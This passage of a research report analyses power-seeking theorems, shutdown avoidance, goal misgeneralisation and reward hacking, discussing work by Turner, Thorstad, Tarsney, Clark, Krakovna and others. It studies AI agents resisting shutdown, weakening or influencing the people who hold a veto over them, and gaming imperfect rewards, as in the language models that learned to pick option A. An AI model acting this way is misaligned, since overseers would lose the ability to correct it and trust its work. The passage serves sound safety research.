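of goals. With nine alternatives, that is 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each of them it does something like counting sheep. If the agent can choose among m such states, the share of goals that favour ending up there is

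m/(m + k).

| Harmless states (with nine alternatives) | Share favouring them, independent rewards | Share if they all have the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 81 | 90% | 10% |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the theorems do predict behaviour, designers can easily remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. That also undermines the original inference from shutdown being only one state.

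A defender can reply that the theorems count only options the agent can choose between, so describing shutdown in more detail doesn't by itself change the result. If the world could turn out in a million ways after the agent is off, but the agent can't influence which, the agent still has only one option. This reply rules out some arbitrary relabelling, but it doesn't answer Dreamland, where the agent really can choose.

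The problem also arises even when the designers use no trick. Suppose a cleaning robot can leave each of ten rooms clean or dirty, which gives 1,024 combinations, and then either stay on and idle or switch itself off. If the model records the rooms' condition after shutdown, there are 1,024 final states with the robot off and as many with it on, so half of all goals favour switching off in the end. If the model has a single "off" state, the share is 1 in 1,025. Pac-Man is like the detailed model because its "game over" screen shows the final configuration. The theorem therefore implies that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, but most may still favour dying later.

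The model needs to record the rooms' condition if the robot might care about the rooms after it is off, but not if its reward stops at shutdown. Choosing the states therefore means assuming something about the robot's goals before anyone counts the goals. The same difficulty arose with the cleaning robot's six ways of disabling its switch.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's other objections are about how much the theorems add to the case that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's version of that case has six premises:

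- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
- This will go as far as the complete disempowerment of humanity.
- That would be an existential catastrophe.

Supporters often use instrumental convergence to defend the premises about alignment and power-seeking. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that they tend to conflate. *Goal realisation* says that some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. *Goal pursuit* says that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* says that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The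 argument needs the third claim, which is by far the hardest to establish. Few people who want money, for example, want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too.

The theorems are mostly about shutdown. Thorstad calls this focus *premise shifting*. If an agent were already pursuing a catastrophic goal, a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't turn it off, but not why it had that goal. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

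Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open. But getting rid of people could also close off options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with, and an agent might value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to argue directly from the tendency to seek POWER. But POWER is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

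This seems right for catastrophic goals, and Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. But resistance to shutdown is worrying even in an agent with only a slightly wrong goal, because its designers might be unable to correct it.

Thorstad also argues that permutations are *motivationally inert*, meaning that we can learn little from them about what an agent will do. In an eight-state environment, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Only one in eight permutations of its values assigns the 3 to shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The theorems would bear on its behaviour if slightly different training could easily have given it permuted values instead.

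Thorstad doubts that an agent could easily have had permuted values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions, most permutations of the person's values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

In this report's terms, Thorstad rejects the reference distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

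The true distribution of goals could also favour avoiding shutdown more often than the count suggests. Suppose a robot gets a positive reward for working in any of nine rooms and nothing when it is off. If its designers mix up the rooms' rewards, staying on is still always optimal. If we count all permutations of the rewards across the ten states, shutdown is optimal in 10% of them, but those are goals that reward being off more than any work, which nobody who wants a useful robot would choose. Here, what designers want is enough to make the case for shutdown avoidance, without showing that most goals favour it.

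The remaining disagreement is largely about what else such an agent would care about. Thorstad points out that language models understand human morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. Turner's thesis answers this kind of argument by pointing out that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. A refusal in conversation is good evidence that the model knows the moral reasons, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent with a real opportunity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accordingly makes the more cautious point that people who expect superintelligent agents to lack moral motivation have to argue for it.

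### Agents with random goals

Decision theorists have studied the thesis without MDPs or training rewards. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that some choices become more likely but not certain. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its options open, keeping its current goals and leaving less to chance. But Gallow would give no better than even odds that the agent makes choices that promote its own survival.

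*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent that maximises expected utility moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution, about which Tarsney assumes only that swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

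An agent's options in a given situation are the *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. Tarsney defines four senses in which situation A can give more power than situation B, and proves how likely a random agent is to choose A:

| A gives more power than B if | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides | more than 1/2 |
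| All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside the set that A offers | 1 |
| A offers more than B after some permutation of the outcomes | at least 1/2 |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set after some permutation | more than 1/2 |

In the second case, A lets the agent improve on B's lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Almost every agent would then accept at least a small risk to get from B to A.

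Tarsney's treatment of survival is more favourable to the thesis than Gallow's. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had died. Survival then removes no options and usually adds some. If surviving instead led to one fixed outcome and dying to another, an agent with randomly chosen goals would be equally likely to prefer either.

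Real choices usually open some options and close others, so these rankings often don't apply. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict which option a random agent would probably choose without information about how common different kinds of agent are. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. One that is happy with only a single outcome gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so a random agent's likely choice depends on how common each kind is.

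This problem largely disappears for agents that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. It predicts less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and no one can get close to absolute power.

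Even then, whether an agent tries to take power depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose failure is worth 0 to an agent, absolute power is worth 1, and it can expect 0.6 if it does nothing. It will try to take power only if the chance of success is above 60%. If it can already expect 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. An agent whose goals are easily satisfied might therefore not try, even at odds that an agent with more demanding goals would accept.

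Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. But Tarsney points out that even a small majority of goals favouring power would matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

### An argument without a distribution over goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid counting goals. As long as people can override an agent, they might stop it before it achieves its goal. If the probability of an override is q and the agent loses L on average when one happens, its expected loss is qL. This is positive for any goal, provided q and L are both positive. Gallow's objection that the result depends on how we select the goals therefore doesn't apply.

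However, Clark's argument restricts the set of goals. The agent must treat its goal as settled, so it doesn't see an override as evidence about what it should want or as a correction of its mistakes. Its goal must not depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. It must also have complete and consistent preferences, and some proposals for making agents accept shutdown deliberately avoid giving them such preferences. If an agent is uncertain about its goal, the incentive can reverse, because it might learn something useful from an override.

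A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing people, but Clark argues that it may not rule out weakening their control. The agent could make itself indispensable or influence the few people who can override it, so that they still could but don't. If the goal adds up the welfare of billions of people, harm to a few overseers hardly counts against this plan. This assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that the agent sees no value in their corrections.

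The size of the loss still matters, as it did for the recommender system that could gain a hundredth of a click by polarising its user. If there is a 1% chance of an override that would halve what the agent could achieve, removing the veto is worth 0.5% of what it could achieve. The agent would remove the veto only if it expected to lose less than that by trying, including through the risk of failure. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". There is also disagreement about how many AI systems will treat their goals as settled, and Clark notes that nobody has tested whether they would dismiss corrections of their own mistakes.

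## Do the power-seeking results carry over to goals learned in training?

The power-seeking theorems cover every possible goal, including goals that no training run would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They prove that, in certain new situations, avoiding shutdown is still the better choice under most of these goals. This gives a probability for a trained agent only if training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, and experiments suggest that it isn't.

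### Swapping the reward for shutdown

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in one building and learns which action to take in each state it reaches there. Its *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which those actions are optimal. These reward functions can assign very different rewards to states the robot has never reached.

The robot then starts work in a second building. One action there switches it off for good, and the others lead to states that are also new to it. Krakovna and Kramar call this the shutdown setting. They assume that no reward is negative and that the robot receives the reward for "off" only once, when it is switched off.

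A *recurrent state* is one that the robot can be certain of returning to, such as a room where it can stay. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state under a policy that reaches it and keeps returning, with a visit on the first step counting as 1. If the room is one step away and the robot stays there for good, V is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, V is 10.

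Suppose "off" has a reward of 6 and the room has a reward of 0.5. Switching off is worth 6 and staying in the room is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot switches off. If we swap the two rewards, switching off is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 60, so the robot stays on. But swapping the rewards doesn't always make a robot that stays on switch off. If the room has a reward of 2 and "off" has a reward of 1, the robot stays on both before the swap (20 against 1) and after it (10 against 2).

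In general, if switching off is optimal, its reward is at least V times the room's. If V is above 1, "off" therefore has the higher reward, and giving that reward to the room makes staying there better than switching off.

Now suppose n recurrent states have a V above 1. We can turn any goal that favours switching off into n goals that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for "off" with that of each recurrent state in turn. No two of these swaps ever produce the same goal, because the highest reward among the n + 1 states shows which swap we made. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting result, at least n times as many goals in every orbit therefore favour staying on as favour switching off. Among goals with a strict preference, the share that favour staying on is at least

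n/(n + 1).

With nine such states, that is at least nine goals in ten.

The true share can be much higher. If the robot can go directly to any of nine rooms and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, switching off is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room, which happens for one goal in 10 billion. If the robot instead collected the reward for "off" in every later hour, as in the model that Turner and colleagues used, switching off would be optimal for one goal in ten. The size of the majority therefore depends heavily on whether the robot collects the reward for being off once or every hour.

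### Testing the assumptions

The theorem needs weak discounting (a discount factor close to 1). Suppose the nine rooms are in a row, so the robot reaches the first after one step and the last after nine. At a discount factor of 0.9, V is above 1 for all nine rooms and the guaranteed majority is 90%. At 0.5, V is above 1 only for the nearest room, and the guarantee falls to 50%.

Non-negative rewards matter because the robot stops collecting rewards once it switches off. Suppose a room has a reward of 0.5 and "off" has a reward of 1. Staying in the room is worth 5 in total, so the robot stays on. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, staying is worth -5 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot switches off, even though the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed.

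Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the robot can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna has said that future work could probably weaken this assumption. But the proof also seems to require that the robot can't reach the new situation from any state it saw in training, which is not on their list. Suppose an unopened door in the first building leads to the second, and the robot earns 1 an hour by cleaning, for a total of 10. With rewards of 6 for "off" and 0.5 for the room, nothing behind the door is worth more than cleaning. If those two rewards are swapped, the room is worth far more, and a robot with that goal would have opened the door during training, so the swapped goal is no longer compatible with what the robot did.

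The swap also fails if training covered shutdown. Suppose the robot learned to switch off rather than stay in a room with a reward of 1. If we hold that room's reward fixed, "off" must have a reward of at least 10 under every compatible goal. If the nine rooms in the new building have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, staying on is worth at most 9, and the robot switches off under all 362,880 arrangements of those rewards. If "off" has a reward of exactly 10 and the best new room has a reward of 2, the robot stays on under every arrangement. We can't determine from the theorem which case is more realistic.

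Training on shutdown would also achieve little if the learned goal really were a uniform draw from the compatible set. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in training the robot switched off in all nine rooms it visited, although it could have stayed in any of them. A goal is compatible with this behaviour only if its reward for "off" is at least ten times its reward for each of those rooms. High rewards for "off" meet this condition more easily, so the average reward for "off" rises from 1/2 across all goals to 10/11 across compatible ones. In a tenth room that was not part of training, the robot switches off only if that room's reward is less than a tenth of the reward for "off". This has a probability of 1/11, so the robot stays on about 91% of the time.

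In a uniform draw, the tenth room's reward is unrelated to the rewards in the other nine. A learning method that worked this way would hardly generalise from one room to another, but people use neural networks because they generalise.

### Turner's objections

When Krakovna posted the argument online, Turner replied that training was unlikely to produce goals of this kind. Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* had argued that the reward function determines how training updates the network, and that the network need not adopt that function, or anything like it, as a goal.

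Turner's main example was a network that controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. Turner predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to go to that region and search harder for cheese once it was there, and the network's behaviour fitted this. If the network's goal had been drawn uniformly from the compatible set, that behaviour would have been very unlikely, because the vast majority of compatible goals would not send the mouse to the top right. One such goal matches the training reward in the old mazes but rewards only the bottom-left square in new ones.

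The discussion also covered language models. Developers who fine-tune them with reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so even perfect training would not produce the policy with the highest reward. Turner accepted that this puts such models outside the theorem. Krakovna said the result was about standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for language models.

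Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on the original power-seeking theorems and admitted to fantasising about retracting one or both papers, because describing goals as reward functions makes readers worse at reasoning about real trained systems. Turner still expected agents with realistic goals to show instrumental convergence, but saw no valid argument for that in Krakovna's post.

Krakovna agreed that the assumption about goals was strong, and that one can't in general predict from the compatible set how a network will behave in new situations. But she argued that power-seeking might still be predictable, since it would probably help with the kinds of motivation Turner had described. This may well be right, but it is a different argument from the theorem. If training favours a few particular goals, the n/(n + 1) majority no longer applies, and someone has to show that shutdown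 would interfere with those goals.

Rewards for states also leave out some things an agent might care about. Tarsney points out that an agent could be averse to seeking power as such. An agent with random goals would be just as likely to be attracted to it, but developers can try to train the aversion in.

### The coin at the end of the level

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the compatible set with CoinRun, the video game that Ward and colleagues used to test for intentions. CoinRun is the standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning agents.

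Their main agent trained with a discount factor of 0.999 on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin, as in Ward and colleagues' test.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this, because the agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent might have done slightly better just because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it run past coins and keep jumping against the wall at the end.

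A little variety in training made a large difference. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, agents skipped the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as with no random levels, and they did so even less often as the share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

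Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. They scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, and training can end with any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best. Then at least one of these policies pursues the proxy after deployment, since failing in every distinguishing level lowers its average reward by at most 0.01.

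This is an existence claim about policies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they model the possibility of misgeneralisation, not the network's inductive bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma that training "may" produce a misgeneralising agent if it leaves ambiguity between two sufficiently different goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a different training objective, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and training minimises that shortfall. Every policy within 0.01 of the best by this standard is also within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, methods based on this objective misgeneralised less than ordinary training but did not always find such a policy.

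The CoinRun experiment shows that training can select an unintended goal from the compatible set. It is much weaker evidence for the theorem about shutdown, because the experiment had no shutdown choice and running to the right is the kind of simple goal that a biased learning process would favour over a randomly chosen goal.

It may be wrong to describe the agent as having one goal. Koch and colleagues' method trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, leaving the states the critic rated highest.

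Turner cited this result against the idea that networks learn a reward function and maximise it. Another participant in the discussion replied that the critic's estimates don't matter, because the actor's behaviour could still be optimal for some other reward function. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, so the assumption should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in advance.

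### Which goals does training favour?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, either one object or two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Most of the pairs included an object the agent had never been trained to find.

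The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young scored each object based on an agent's choices in some pairs, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. This supports the assumption that agents learn something like a goal. A randomly drawn goal would also give coherent choices, but the agents' preferences depended on their training in a regular way, so the results don't support the uniform draw. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with the training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

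These patterns were regular enough for Brown and Young to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The training reward also violated one of the theorem's other assumptions, because the agents lost 0.1 for every step before they reached the goal.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*). They trained the models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on problems with the correct answer in a random position. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models still solved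 most of the problems.

Every model trained on the same problems with the same reward for correct answers. Solving the problem and choosing A both fitted the training data perfectly, so the compatible set alone can't explain why only some models learned to choose A. Some models that chose A could still do the maths. In one 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option in about two thirds of test problems. A further 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models but not others. In two runs, a smaller Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84% of questions about other subjects.

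Researchers can also build a misgeneralising model on purpose. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer at random as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone then made the model answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

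Barzdukas and colleagues call such models existence proofs and don't expect them to closely resemble natural failures, since they put both policies into the model themselves. But they suggest that real training may also select among behaviours a model already has, and they cite reports of recent models reasoning about how a grader will probably score them.

### When the new situation is similar to the old one

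Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about a new situation that shares no states with training. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, instead start with an agent that shuts down and ask whether it will still do so after a small change. In theory, an optimal agent that gets negative rewards everywhere except when it is off will shut down as soon as it can, though this makes it useless for most tasks.

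Their first theorem is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state is too similar to shutdown. Environments are similar if their rewards and transition probabilities are close. The theorem doesn't cover goal misgeneralisation, because applying it requires knowing which reward function the agent is nearly optimal for.

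The condition about similar states is necessary. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment in which every action that used to switch the agent off instead leads to a state where it "plays dead". There it can choose an action that gives a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape at each step. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the agent stays for 10,000 steps on average and then resumes its activities. The change to the environment can be arbitrarily small, yet nearly optimal agents now never shut down. This is an existence claim about environments, and the example is rather artificial because the change makes real shutdown impossible. It is more like a faulty off switch than an agent that refuses to use a working one.

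The second theorem needs no assumption about goals, which makes it more relevant to language models. It treats the model as a fixed policy whose output changes only gradually as the internal representation of its input changes. The theorem limits how far the probability of shutdown can fall below the level measured in tests when the inputs in deployment are slightly different. Gunter and colleagues warn that the input changes it allows may be too small to be useful in practice, and that a model could satisfy both theorems while resisting shutdown for some time before complying.

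## Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so training usually optimises a *proxy reward* that only approximates the *true reward*, the one they care about. Apart from some special cases, every imperfect proxy allows some change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This means only that such a pair of policies exists. Whether training makes such a change depends on which policies it can produce, how hard it optimises the proxy, and where the proxy's errors lie.

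### One pair of policies is enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of discounted reward under the two functions. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse. The definition doesn't depend on how much worse, or on whether a learning algorithm would ever make the switch.

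Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. To gain a proxy point, the robot must clean one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most true reward it can lose in exchange is 1, by leaving the kitchen dirty. Raising the proxy reward therefore never lowers the true reward, so this proxy is unhackable.

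Now suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Of the 28 possible pairs of policies, this is the only one that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. That one pair is enough to make the rewards hackable, even though a robot that starts out cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic never switches from the better policy in the pair to the worse one.

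The definition is also symmetric, which makes it stricter than it needs to be. If a dishwashing robot's possible policies include solving climate change, switching from that policy to washing dishes raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that such a robot is very unlikely to discover the climate policy.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy for the attic and bedroom is safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, its proxy score rises to 0.6 but its true reward falls to 0.6.

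Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any policy set that contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. On such a set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

This is because a policy's total reward is linear in its visit counts, which are the visit distributions from the power-seeking theorems with each action in a state counted separately. Each reward function therefore has a direction in visit-count space in which its total rises fastest. Let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors in these directions for the two rewards, with an angle θ between them. A small movement along u₁ − u₂ changes the first total in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to −(1 − cos θ), so unless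 θ is zero, the first rises and the second falls. From any point in an open set, a small enough movement in any direction that visit counts can take stays inside the set, so the set always contains a bad pair.

For the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, the angle is about 35°. The bad direction is to clean those two rooms slightly more often and the kitchen much less often.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't make the proxy unhackable, since both sets contain open sets. But the theorem puts no lower limit on the harm. Although the pairs of rewards at θ = 1° and θ = 90° are both hackable, the true total falls in proportion to sin(θ/2) per unit of movement along u₁ − u₂, which is about 80 times smaller at 1° than at 90°.

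Finite policy sets are different because there are gaps between the policies. Suppose we gradually turn the true reward towards one that disagrees with it. Two policies have to tie before they change places in the ranking. At the first tie, the turned reward differs from the true one but hasn't reversed any ranking, so it is an unhackable proxy. With a continuum of policies there is no first tie, because some pair changes places as soon as the reward starts to turn.

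*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction to this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally, which makes it useless. Even with this correction, the finite case gives little reassurance about neural networks. A computer can store only finitely many of them, but their policies lie so close together that an unhackable proxy would probably have to match the true reward almost exactly.

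### From "ever" to "by how much"

The same paper extends the argument to *world models*, learned approximations of an environment's transition probabilities that an agent can use for planning. A world model is *exploitable* if some policy scores higher than another under the model but lower under the true probabilities.

The original proof doesn't apply here because total reward isn't linear in the transition probabilities. But total reward is a smooth function of the policy's action probabilities, so we can compare its gradients under the two models. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy will raise total reward under one model and lower it under the other. If they point the same way everywhere, the two models rank all policies alike. An imperfect world model is therefore exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, with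 the same exceptions as for rewards.

Taken literally, this result would condemn every world model that isn't perfect for ranking policies. The paper therefore also introduces a weaker notion. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different one by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models are not ε-exploitable as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

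H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of at most 1 per hour, and its designers would accept a disagreement worth one hour's reward. If the world model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 hours, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A horizon of 101 hours requires an error of at most 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead requires an error a hundred times smaller, or ten times smaller if the accepted disagreement grows in proportion to the total reward.

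If a proxy reward is within δ of the true reward for every state and action, then for any policy their discounted totals differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Optimising the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of true reward compared with optimising the true reward itself. With an error of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, that is at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10. The proxy is still hackable, but the loss may be too small to matter to the designers.

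This guarantee is hard to use because the error must be small *everywhere*. Developers usually measure a reward's accuracy on a sample of cases, and optimisation can move the system towards cases that the sample hardly covers.

### Rare errors

This problem arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

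Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one kind of bad response, which it scores above all others. The language model produces such a response once in 10,000 times, so the reward model looks almost perfect on a random sample. Now suppose the developers use *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a bad response is 0.1% for n = 10, about 10% for n = 1,000 and 99.8% for n = 60,000. A bad response is possible in all three cases, but its probability depends on how hard the developers optimise.

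*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people's choices happened to favour. It gives an example in which RLHF makes acceptable responses less common even though the reward seems predictive in training.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the starting model. For probabilities P after training and Q before it, this is

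KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence from the starting model is large if training makes the model often produce responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how useful it is to penalise this divergence depends on the *tail* of the proxy reward's error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

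For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. If training raises this chance to one in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Training can get the same gain from errors above a million with a KL divergence of 0.00003. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), errors above 1,000 are so improbable that getting the same gain from them requires a KL divergence of about 1.5.

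With heavy-tailed error, some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but no more true utility than that model. This is another existence claim, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

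To see which case is more realistic, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous set based on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The starting model was very unlikely to produce the highest-scoring text they found. Giving that text as 1% of responses would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting model, and would have raised average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might still find a worse case.

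Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, though still right on average at every level of quality. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example of this kind in which selecting for ever higher scores ends up with responses of average quality, even though the error has a light tail.

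### How often does the true reward fall?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This follows only if optimisation will move from one policy to another that scores higher on the learned reward but lower on the true one, and they call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated MDPs. For each environment, the researchers drew a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

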